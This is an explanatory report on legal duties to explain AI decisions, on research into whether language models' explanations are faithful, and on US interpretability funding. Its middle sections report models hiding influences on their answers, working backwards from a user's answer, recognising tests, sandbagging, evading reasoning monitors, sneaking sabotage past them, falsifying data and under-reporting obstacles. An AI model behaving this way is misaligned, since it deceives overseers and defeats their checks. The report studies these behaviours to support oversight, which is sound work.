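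Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender using a points-based scoring system can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified. If those people averaged 30 points for payment history and the applicant got 12, she fell short by 18. If she fell short by only 5 on length of employment, payment history ranks higher as a reason. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. But it must give the actual reasons, even if it is unclear to her how they relate to creditworthiness.

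A language model does not award points for each factor, so the bank would need another way to find the reasons. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender cannot use an algorithm so complex that the lender is unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the bureau noted that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, in September 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from its sample form if that reason does not reflect the real one.

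The footnote comes closer to requiring faithfulness than anything in the AI Act's two articles. A bank using SHAP would have to show that debts actually affected its agent's decision more than the missed payment did. The removal test in NIST's review would provide some of that evidence, but the bureau did not say when such black-box evidence would be insufficient.

These circulars are guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's current status before relying on it. The statute and the regulation themselves require lenders to give specific reasons, so that duty would remain even if the bureau withdrew either circular.

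### South Korea's duty and the limits of feasibility

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used for loan screening and hiring. Businesses that supply such AI, or products and services that use it, must draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it, and an overview of the data used to develop and run the system. The Act also sets out the general principle that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles. The government announced a grace period of at least a year on fines.

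The overview of training data goes beyond the reasons for refusal that American law requires. It resembles what the Future of Life Institute asked NIST for, and a bank that rents its language model would have to get most of the overview from the developer. However, the business only has to explain as far as is technically feasible, and the general principle has a similar limit.

This limit matters for models that nobody fully understands. In Korea, if the bank cannot discover why its agent refused someone, it arguably owes that person less of an explanation. Under the American bureau's reading, the bank may not use the agent for that decision. According to Nannini, Selbst and Powles take a similar view of the GDPR, arguing that a company cannot lawfully deploy a system it cannot explain. This approach gives lenders a reason to choose simpler models or pay for better explanations. The Korean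 approach is easier on businesses but gives them less reason to investigate a system they already use.

### Reasons as a means of contesting a decision

Defenders of these duties argue that people need reasons to contest a decision. According to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, a refused applicant who gets no reasons cannot tell whether the bank made a mistake or discriminated against her, and so cannot judge whether to complain. If the bank counted a missed payment that belonged to someone with the same name, she can correct the record only if she knows that it counted. BEUC wants companies to offer explanations without being asked, and wants consumers to have a clear way to complain if an explanation is unsatisfactory.

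The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a more general version, which Nannini summarises as an interest in "informed self-advocacy". People live under institutions they did not choose and cannot easily leave, so they need explanations to represent their own interests, follow the rules, and hold decision-makers to account. Jongepier and Keymolen add that none of this depends on a machine being involved. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that if someone had a right to reasons from a human official, replacing the official with software should not remove that right.

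The best-known objection to the duty to explain is that it may do little good. Edwards and Veale warn of the "illusion of a legal right", in which a company can keep making poor decisions as long as it gives some explanation, even one nobody can use. They prefer measures that improve the decisions themselves, such as assessing a system's effects before deployment. Others would shift the burden from individuals to auditors and regulators, who can examine many cases at once.

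This objection is strong against BEUC's suggestion that an explanation could show that a system used biased data or had not been properly validated. One refused applicant will rarely be able to see this, since bias usually shows up in a comparison between groups of applicants. The objection is weaker against the original argument about correcting errors. An audit of 10,000 loans might show that the bank's agent was fair overall without revealing that it had refused her because of someone else's missed payment.

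An applicant can generally contest a refusal without mechanistic interpretability. She needs to know which facts affected the decision, whether they were accurate, and what would have changed the result. She also needs the stated reasons to be true, or she may spend months disputing her debts when the agent had relied on her postcode. Access to the agent's internals could help an expert check this for her, but the laws do not specify a method.

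### A model that decides about nobody

The argument from contestability depends on a decision about a person, and a developer that trains a general-purpose language model has not yet made one. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require information about a system's logic only when it is used for automated decision-making about people. An American lender owes reasons only to an applicant, and Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where there is a deployer and an affected person.

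The AI Act also distinguishes between a model and a system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's FAQ, a model becomes part of an AI system only once someone adds components such as a user interface. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, and it is high-risk if its use falls within the relevant categories. So the bank's loan agent can trigger a duty to give the applicant an explanation, even though the model inside it does not. The model's developer has separate duties under another chapter of the Act.

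The SCHUFA ruling may not extend the GDPR's duty to a developer that supplies a model for the bank to instruct and run. The ruling made a credit agency responsible for its score even though another company made the final choice, but the agency had calculated that score for a particular person. The developer is in a weaker position to explain the refusal and probably isn't the controller. The analogy would be much closer if the developer itself offered a service that scored named applicants.

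The bank may therefore have to explain an output of a model it did not train and whose internals it cannot inspect. Article 25 of the AI Act helps somewhat by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This access could include the model's internals, but the article does not require that.

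The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, to order access to certain AI systems and explanations of them. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum), the Office is responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. The Office can use this power without a decision against an individual, such as a loan refusal. But the power applies to systems, and the Office has to decide what to ask for.

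## Why are explanations of outputs not enough for frontier models?

Several of the laws on automated decisions require the bank to give true reasons for a decision but leave it to work out what those reasons are. The bank could use an attribution method or the agent's own account, then check the reasons by testing how the agent behaves. Researchers have found serious faults in both kinds of explanation, and frontier models now often recognise when they are being tested.

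### Attribution methods that disagree

SHAP put the effect of our applicant's debts at −0.20 and that of her missed payment at −0.10. Two simpler rules use the same model outputs but give different figures. Removing only the debts from the full application raises the score by 0.25, and removing only the missed payment raises it by 0.15. Adding each entry on its own to an empty form lowers the score by 0.15 for the debts and 0.05 for the missed payment. The debts count for less than twice as much as the missed payment under the removal rule, but three times as much under the adding rule. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the rules measure different things, and the bank can choose which one to report.

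Researchers had a similar dispute about attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each earlier word as it processes the current one. Barez and colleagues write that these weights seemed to offer insight into the model until critics in 2019 questioned whether they explained its behaviour.

Attributions can also be manipulated. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites work in which SHAP attributed a model's decisions to harmless features when the model was using sensitive ones. NIST's review had already described the same kind of manipulation for LIME. A regulator who sees only a bank's SHAP table cannot tell whether the bank has done this.

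### How Claude added 36 and 59

A language model can also explain itself in words, and simple arithmetic shows how far the words can be from the computation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. They traced the circuit behind the answer and found two routes running in parallel:

1. **Rough size.** Units for "a number near 36" plus "a number near 60" activated a unit for "a sum near 92".
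2. **Last digit.** Units for "ends in 6" plus "ends in 9" activated a unit for "a sum that ends in 5".

The two results together pick out 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9 tens. This method, which is taught in school, gives the right answer, but the trace showed that Claude had used the two parallel routes instead.

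The researchers think Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned the explanation from text in which people describe carrying the 1, and it learned to add by whatever method produced correct sums during training. If so, Claude was not lying, because it had no access to its own method.

The team also had causal evidence for the last-digit route. The unit for "6 plus 9" was active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the year of publication was 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced that unit with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The research institute IAIFI describes separate work in which an MIT group found that language models encode numbers as helices when they add, which also differs from the school method.

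A wrong account of addition does little harm when the sum is right. In another, more worrying example from Anthropic, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user mentioned getting 4 as the final answer. The trace showed Claude working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and presenting that as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's working changed to fit. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude did the calculation it wrote down, and a misleading suggestion did not change the result.

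Our loan agent could work backwards in the same way, first deciding to refuse the loan and then writing an affordability calculation to support the refusal. The applicant would read a sensible calculation that had not affected the decision. But each of these traces covers a single problem, so we cannot tell from them how often this happens.

### Do reasoning models mention the hints they follow?

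Researchers measure how often models omit a real influence from their written reasoning by adding one to the prompt. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer. A second model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue's effect, and merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

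The study compared ordinary language models with three reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before answering. The table gives the share of switched answers in which the model acknowledged the cue.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
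| A black square beside one answer | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for one answer | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| A planted answer that the model appears to have given earlier | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

When the user only asked "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero. The cues made the reasoning models switch in roughly 10% to 30% of cases, compared with 1% to 5% from chance and small changes in wording. Chance or wording may therefore have caused a few of the silent switches, but far too few to explain the gaps.

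Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the difference between the two kinds of model. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model, a second model that scores the whole response, whereas DeepSeek mainly rewarded R1 for correct final answers. When GPT-4o was used in place of a reward model, it favored responses that did not mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because the researchers had no access to the reward models that developers use.

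In a later experiment in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

### Higher rates in 2026, and a measurement problem

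The largest test of this kind since then gives higher figures. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the models had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. A second method, which combined a keyword search with a panel of three other models, put the figure at 82.6%. Six of the 12 models show how much depends on the judge:

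| Model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by the first method and first by the second. DeepSeek-R1's rate is also nearly double what Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. A regulator that set a minimum rate, say 80%, would therefore also have to specify the hints and the judge.

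How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases and a professor's opinion in 53.9%. When the hint was that the model itself had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, the rate fell to 35.5%. Model size made little difference.

All these figures concern the reasoning, which the user may never see. In a rougher count based only on keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases from the same experiment. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

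Young takes the gap to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. It may have a simpler cause, since the prompt asked the models to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. Either way, the refused applicant gets only the final answer, while the bank can keep the reasoning and check whether the two match.

### Written reasoning as partial evidence

A model's written reasoning can help people detect misconduct even when it is incomplete. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that a model can hide a simple influence on its answer but not a complicated one, because it has to write down any calculation too hard to do in a single pass through the network. They tested this only on Google's Gemini models.

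In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly without help. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag near the question. The model had to work out a complex hint, for example by numbering the letters from A = 0, adding X and D, and taking the remainder after dividing by 4. The sum is 23 + 3 = 26 and the remainder is 2, so the hint points to option C.

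All 11 models followed simple hints more often than chance, and often without mentioning them. The rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it exceeded chance by 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and by 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, this excess fell to around zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always showed the calculation. The largest excess with complex hints was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different type of complex hint.

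This is good evidence that reading a model's reasoning can catch some behaviour that requires hard thinking. But the experiment cannot distinguish a model that was unable to decode the hint from one that decoded it and did not use it. What counts as hard also depends on the model. Most of the models needed to write out long multiplications, while Claude Opus 4.8 did almost as well without writing them out. As models manage more in a single pass, they will have less need to write down their reasoning.

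Models often wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't have to, and the rate at which they followed a complex hint without saying so was at most 30% for every combination of model and hint. Dhoot and colleagues warn that models could stop writing out their reasoning if developers trained them against a monitor that reads it.

There are already signs that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, states that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes less incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages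 inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI still values the reasoning because actions alone rarely show whether a model failed on purpose or by mistake, but it concluded that developers also need auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought".

### Tests that models recognise

If a model's account of itself is unreliable, we can watch what it does instead. We tested the loan agent earlier by comparing its refusals with and without the penalty for unpaid loans. That comparison is informative only if the agent treats both batches of applications as real work. An agent that recognised the test might approve everyone who deserved a loan, then go back to protecting its score afterwards.

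Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's frontier model Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were evaluating it. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model openly showed this awareness about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards.

Anthropic then looked inside the model and found representations of concepts such as fake or suspicious content, which had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests far less and in some cases misbehaved more. Apparently, recognising tests affected the model's behaviour even when it didn't say it had recognised them, although the suppression could have had other effects too. Even with these representations suppressed, the model behaved at least as well as earlier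 Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of the improvement. Anthropic did not think the model was trying to fool anyone, and suspected that noticing a test reminded it of its ethical principles. Even so, a model that behaves well when it notices a test may not do so elsewhere.

By 2026 the reported rates were higher. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But the system card also describes a honeypot test, in which a model working on very hard hacking problems can take a forbidden shortcut. Astra's reasoning in this test was often about how OpenAI would grade it, and especially about whether the task was impossible on purpose.

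Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, tested Astra in six simulated environments. In one of them, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra wrote that it was under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

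A model's awareness that it may be in a test also makes bad results harder to interpret. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified the flaws that gave it away. If it attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real deployments. The institute was not reassured, because other models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

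OpenAI tried to make its own test more realistic by replaying the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, and Sol did in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model had mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is the best evidence in the card that the improvement is real. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI also identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning contains less information that would incriminate it, which could account for some of the drop in flags.

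The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz infers that future versions will always recognise tests, and suspects that this one deliberately underperformed on some biology evaluations. Even if both guesses are wrong, similar scores from two models are hard to compare if one recognises tests more often.

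### The case for inspection is still unproven

A bank or regulator should not accept a language model's plausible explanation as true without separate evidence, and for frontier models a good test result is only weak evidence. Most explanations may still be true. In Young's experiment, the best model acknowledged nine out of ten hints that had changed its answers.

The failures of output explanations are a good reason to fund research on inspecting model internals, but they don't show that the research will succeed. The hint experiments exposed unfaithful reasoning without white-box access. The arithmetic and cosine traces did require access, but the researchers had chosen short problems and, in the cosine case, already had a clear idea of what they would find. Even so, the cosine trace did not reveal why Claude relied on the user's answer. Sengupta and colleagues, who want developers to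 design models to be inspected, cite research suggesting that several mechanistic explanations can fit the same behaviour, a complaint people also made about attribution. Barez and colleagues treat it as an open question whether understanding a model's workings makes it safer.

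## How did interpretability enter US national plans, and what is being funded?

The US government made interpretability a national research priority in July 2025, when the White House published America's AI Action Plan. The Plan recommended a research programme led by DARPA, the military research agency, which had already run a programme on explainable AI. DARPA's partners would be the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models. DARPA and NSF launched the programme, AI Forge, in June 2026, working closely with CAISI. None of this is binding law, so it does not oblige any developer to inspect a model, and it gives our refused loan applicant no new rights.

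### From explaining results to "inner workings"

Earlier White House plans had discussed opaque AI systems. The first National AI R&D Strategic Plan, published in 2016 to guide federal research spending, treated opacity as a difficulty for users, such as doctors who need explanations to justify a diagnosis or treatment. It called for systems that could explain their results to users. The 2019 edition kept that passage. The 2023 edition kept the broader strategy on AI safety and security and added one on international collaboration.

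The interpretability section of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025; plain-text copy in the AGORA policy database) starts instead with the model itself: "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." The plan says that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It adds that this can make a system's behaviour hard to predict, which makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence or other work where lives are at stake.

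That passage combines the questions we separated for the loan agent, and an answer to one may not answer the others. Prediction also doesn't always require an explanation. A bank that has watched its agent handle 50,000 applications can probably predict next month's refusal rate well, as long as the applications stay similar. The drafters' worry makes more sense for unfamiliar situations, which military users will often face, because past behaviour is a poor guide there.

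The drafters may have chosen the example only because it is easy to follow, but it leaves the goal unclear for whoever spends the money. Researchers could claim to be responding to the Plan either by building a better tool for explaining single outputs or by mapping a model's internal mechanisms.

The beneficiary also changed from people like our applicant, whom explanation duties serve, to the official or officer who needs to understand the system they rely on. The Action Plan's stated aim is for the United States to use AI to its "fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains".

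The section ends with three recommended actions:

1. DARPA should lead a technology development programme, with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness.
2. The next National AI R&D Strategic Plan should make fundamental advances in these three areas a priority.
3. The defence, energy and homeland security departments, CAISI, NSF and academic partners should organise a hackathon in which US academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities.

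The Plan groups interpretability with AI control (here, making systems reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping them working under deliberate attack). It gives interpretability no separate programme or budget.

The Plan's argument for open-weight models, which anyone can download, is also relevant to interpretability, although it doesn't mention the subject. The Plan notes that academic research often relies on access to a model's weights and training data. Without open-weight models, most university researchers would have only black-box access to a capable system. The Plan lets developers decide whether to release weights.

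### Who asked for the section?

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting. The Plan incorporated feedback from more than 10,000 public comments, according to a January hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026).

At least one policy group had asked for something close to the section. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* collection called for OSTP and NSF to name critical areas of "AI assurance and security" as research priorities in both the Action Plan and the next Strategic Plan. It gave DARPA as an example of an agency that should explain what its expertise could contribute. The Action Plan did give DARPA the lead, but the overlap does not show that the proposal influenced the drafters, because assurance and security are much broader than interpretability and DARPA was an obvious choice after its earlier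 programme.

Some people working on alignment welcomed the programme once it existed. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a June 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, called the project a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military applications. The post is not evidence of who had pressed for the section a year earlier.

### In and out of the budget guidance

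OSTP and the White House budget office send agencies a memo each year on their research priorities. Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, and Russell Vought, the budget director, sent the one for fiscal year 2027 in September 2025, as reported in Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In it, the White House (2025) listed four areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research:

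- new AI architectures
- techniques that perform well or need less data
- "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems"
- robustness, resilience and security against attack

The memo did not define interpretability. It put better methods for evaluating AI in a separate list of additional priorities, so at least on paper the White House distinguished understanding a model from measuring its performance. Memos like this guide agencies' budget requests, but Congress decides how much funding the agencies receive.

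A year later, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) set out the priorities for fiscal year 2028 and no longer mentioned interpretability. Its main AI priority is the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Kratsios and Vought write that the mission avoids "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". The memo's long list of topics in mathematics and computer science includes cryptography, optimisation and the measurement of uncertainty, but nothing on how trained models work inside.

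The omission did not cancel AI Forge, which was then seven weeks old. The White House may have left interpretability out because it considered the subject covered, or because it expected companies to pay for it. An agency that wanted to fund interpretability could cite the September 2025 memo directly, but in 2026 it would have to fit the same project under a more general heading.

Interpretability then returned in a different document, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which updated the official list of critical and emerging technologies in August 2026. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* lists the 12 subfields under AI and autonomy, including "interpretability and control". In the strategy, the White House asks agencies to keep a dedicated focus on US leadership in the listed technologies. Listing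 interpretability as one of 12 subfields in one of 15 technology areas is a fairly weak commitment, especially since the White House described the subfields as illustrations.

The Action Plan's second recommendation seems to be unfulfilled, because the new National AI R&D Strategic Plan does not appear to have been published by the end of October 2026. The evidence is indirect but consistent: the plan is not among the releases that the White House science office posted between May and October, Kratsios and Vought do not mention it in their July memo, and DARPA cited the Action Plan, not a Strategic Plan, as a basis for AI Forge.

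The missing Strategic Plan is supposed to guide federal AI research as a whole. It is easily confused with the national security strategy for AI, which The Next Web describes as a plan that OSTP "still owes". The White House promised that document in its August strategy, along with more detailed strategies for other individual technologies.

There is little record of the hackathon either. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audits all 103 recommendations. As of 27 August, seven had a completed public output, 54 were partly implemented, and nine were in progress. The auditors could not publicly verify the remaining 33. The audit does not discuss the hackathon or AI Forge, but it reports that CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. Agencies have therefore moved faster on testing models than on understanding them. This is unsurprising because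 CAISI can evaluate a model with existing methods.

### How AI Forge defines interpretability

AI Forge began with a workshop in January 2026. Eight frontier AI companies attended, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies and other government officials. They were to agree on problems that matter for national security and that companies were not already solving. DARPA's accounts list no universities among the participants, although universities will do the research.

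On 1 June 2026, DARPA and NSF announced the programme and published the resulting 15 research challenges, five each for interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026). DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months.

The full report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, defines interpretability as the science of making AI systems' "behavior, decisions, and impacts" understandable to humans. This definition is much closer to what we have called explainability than to mechanistic interpretability. It does not mention weights, activations or causes, and a clear letter to a refused applicant could arguably satisfy it. It also differs from NIST's 2023 definition, under which interpretability concerns the meaning of a system's output, even though a centre at NIST helped design the programme.

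DARPA's objective, "operational interpretability", narrows the definition somewhat. The methods should suit particular users, address both internal mechanisms and the behaviour of black-box systems, and prove useful on benchmarks relevant to real missions. They should help staff understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty and anticipate when it will fail. DARPA's earlier programme on explainable AI had a similar focus on users. The main addition is an explicit focus on mechanisms, which is clearest in the first challenge.

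### Five challenges, with and without access to internals

The first challenge is to scale up causal interpretability. DARPA says that many current methods provide only correlations, such as "this feature mattered". It wants to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how they will behave under stress, and how they change while the system is running.

In our earlier example, damping the loan agent's representation of likely default gives causal evidence about one decision. DARPA is asking researchers to go further and use the mechanism to predict the agent's behaviour in a case new to it, such as an applicant with large debts and much larger savings. They can then run the case, and a wrong prediction would show that their account of the mechanism was incomplete.

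This is a better standard than the Action Plan's, because an explanation that merely sounds right would fail it. But DARPA does not state how accurate the predictions must be, or how much of a model's behaviour they must cover. A team could succeed on a few well-chosen mechanisms and still be far from auditing a frontier model.

In the second challenge, by contrast, DARPA asks how investigators can, "without access to model internals", find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions. Suppose the loan agent keeps notes between applications. In March it wrongly records that people who work for one employer tend to default, and in June it starts refusing those applicants. Investigators could rerun the June applications with the note deleted. If the refusals disappear, the note caused them, although investigators still don't know why the agent wrote it.

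This work would help any organisation that rents a frontier model and can't examine its weights. It is not mechanistic interpretability, but DARPA can include both challenges under one heading because its definition covers any method that makes a system's behaviour understandable.

The third challenge is to automate explanations, since experts cannot analyse every model by hand. The software would have to produce explanations for different users and work with images, sound and other sensor data as well as text. DARPA warns that such software could generate "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and make people trust a system too much. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was a small example of this. DARPA therefore wants continuous verification, which for claims about a mechanism will usually mean checking the explanation against the model's internals.

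The fourth challenge concerns agents. Most circuit tracing still explains one token at a time, and DARPA wants to explain a system's whole sequence of actions, including how it formed goals, planned, used tools and updated its memory. When a monitor detects unusual behaviour, the tools should generate explanations that investigators can test. One idea is to collect behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, which might link an anomaly to a particular stage of training. DARPA also hopes to reconstruct an agent's internal state.

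The fifth challenge, how people can evaluate AI systems that do scientific research beyond human expertise, has the weakest connection to interpretability. DARPA wants evidence packages that combine proofs, code, experiments and expert judgements, so that other scientists can rely on the results. Checking this evidence need not involve interpretability, since a mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

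Some work on model internals also appears outside the five interpretability challenges, so counting only those would underestimate how much of the programme could involve white-box research. Under AI control, DARPA suggests correcting agents while they run, for example by activation steering, which changes a model's activations to change its behaviour. Another control challenge covers agents that recognise a test and "game" it.

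### The second cycle

In autumn 2026, the programme reorganised its challenges for a second cycle. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, lists nine challenges in four areas, the fourth being AI assurance. Only two challenges, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability", come under interpretability.

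| First-cycle challenge | Does it use model internals? | Closest second-cycle heading |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Yes | Both interpretability headings |
| Black-box analysis of long failures | No | Establish Causal Accountability |
| Automated interpretability | Not specified | None |
| Interpretability of agents | In part | None |
| Evaluation of AI for science | Not specified | Verify Scientific Outputs, under AI assurance |

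Judging by the headings, the programme moved the scientific challenge to a more suitable area. Automated explanation and the interpretability of agents are no longer listed separately, although work on either could continue within the two remaining challenges. Agents are now most prominent under AI control, where the main question is whether people can keep effective authority over them as objectives change.

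The new guiding question for interpretability is whether people can detect emerging failures early enough to act, establish what caused them, and learn how to correct them. This is more practical than the June definition and easier to test. But neither heading mentions internal mechanisms, whereas the first cycle reserved one challenge for causes inside the model. A team could now try to predict failures from logs, or trace their causes by rerunning past interactions, without examining the model's internals.

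The narrower focus could still help, because a programme that funds only a few short projects will struggle to make progress on 15 broad problems. A method that reliably warned of failures would also be valuable whatever access to the model it used. But the narrower focus makes work with no immediate operational use, such as finding out how models represent goals, harder to justify under either heading.

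### Small grants and no recorded awards

AI Forge funds "Project Ventures", university-led research projects lasting up to a year. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, DARPA gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" per project and expects several awards a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists a cap of $1.5 million for the first cycle, including salaries and overheads. Applicants left computing costs out of that total.

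DARPA's programme page gives no overall budget and lists no awards. It reports nearly 130 responses to the request for information. An undated GovSignals page reports 129 participating institutions, no active Project Ventures and no published outcomes.

The sums are small. If DARPA made six awards at the first-cycle cap and divided them equally among the three research areas, interpretability would receive $3 million. It could receive less, because each university can submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, and may choose robustness or control instead. The White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission in July 2026, but Genesis has a far broader purpose, so comparing the two gives only a rough guide to priorities.

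The selection process is quick by government standards. Riverside Research, which manages the solicitation, sends five-page proposals to a governing council. The council invites some teams to pitch and then chooses the winners. Teams are expected to share their results under permissive open-source licences, so other researchers, including those at AI companies, should be able to use any new tools.

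The schedule may be too quick for basic research. Projects last 12 months but the challenges change every six, so the programme may rewrite a team's challenge before the team finishes. Researchers improving an existing tool can work at that pace, but those who discover halfway through that the tool doesn't measure what they thought would have little time to start again.

### What will universities be able to inspect?

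DARPA argues that these problems need public funding because they lack an immediate commercial payoff, so companies underfund them. The programme manager, Marge (2026), puts it more strongly in his slides, *Frontier AI for National Security*: "The market will not solve this organically".

That argument is only partly convincing for interpretability. Anthropic did the arithmetic and cosine traces itself, and AI companies have good commercial reasons to find out why their models fail. The case is stronger for problems specific to government, such as investigating a failure in a military system months after deployment. It is also stronger where independence matters, because a company that studies its own model decides what to publish, and the government may want researchers who can check the company's account.

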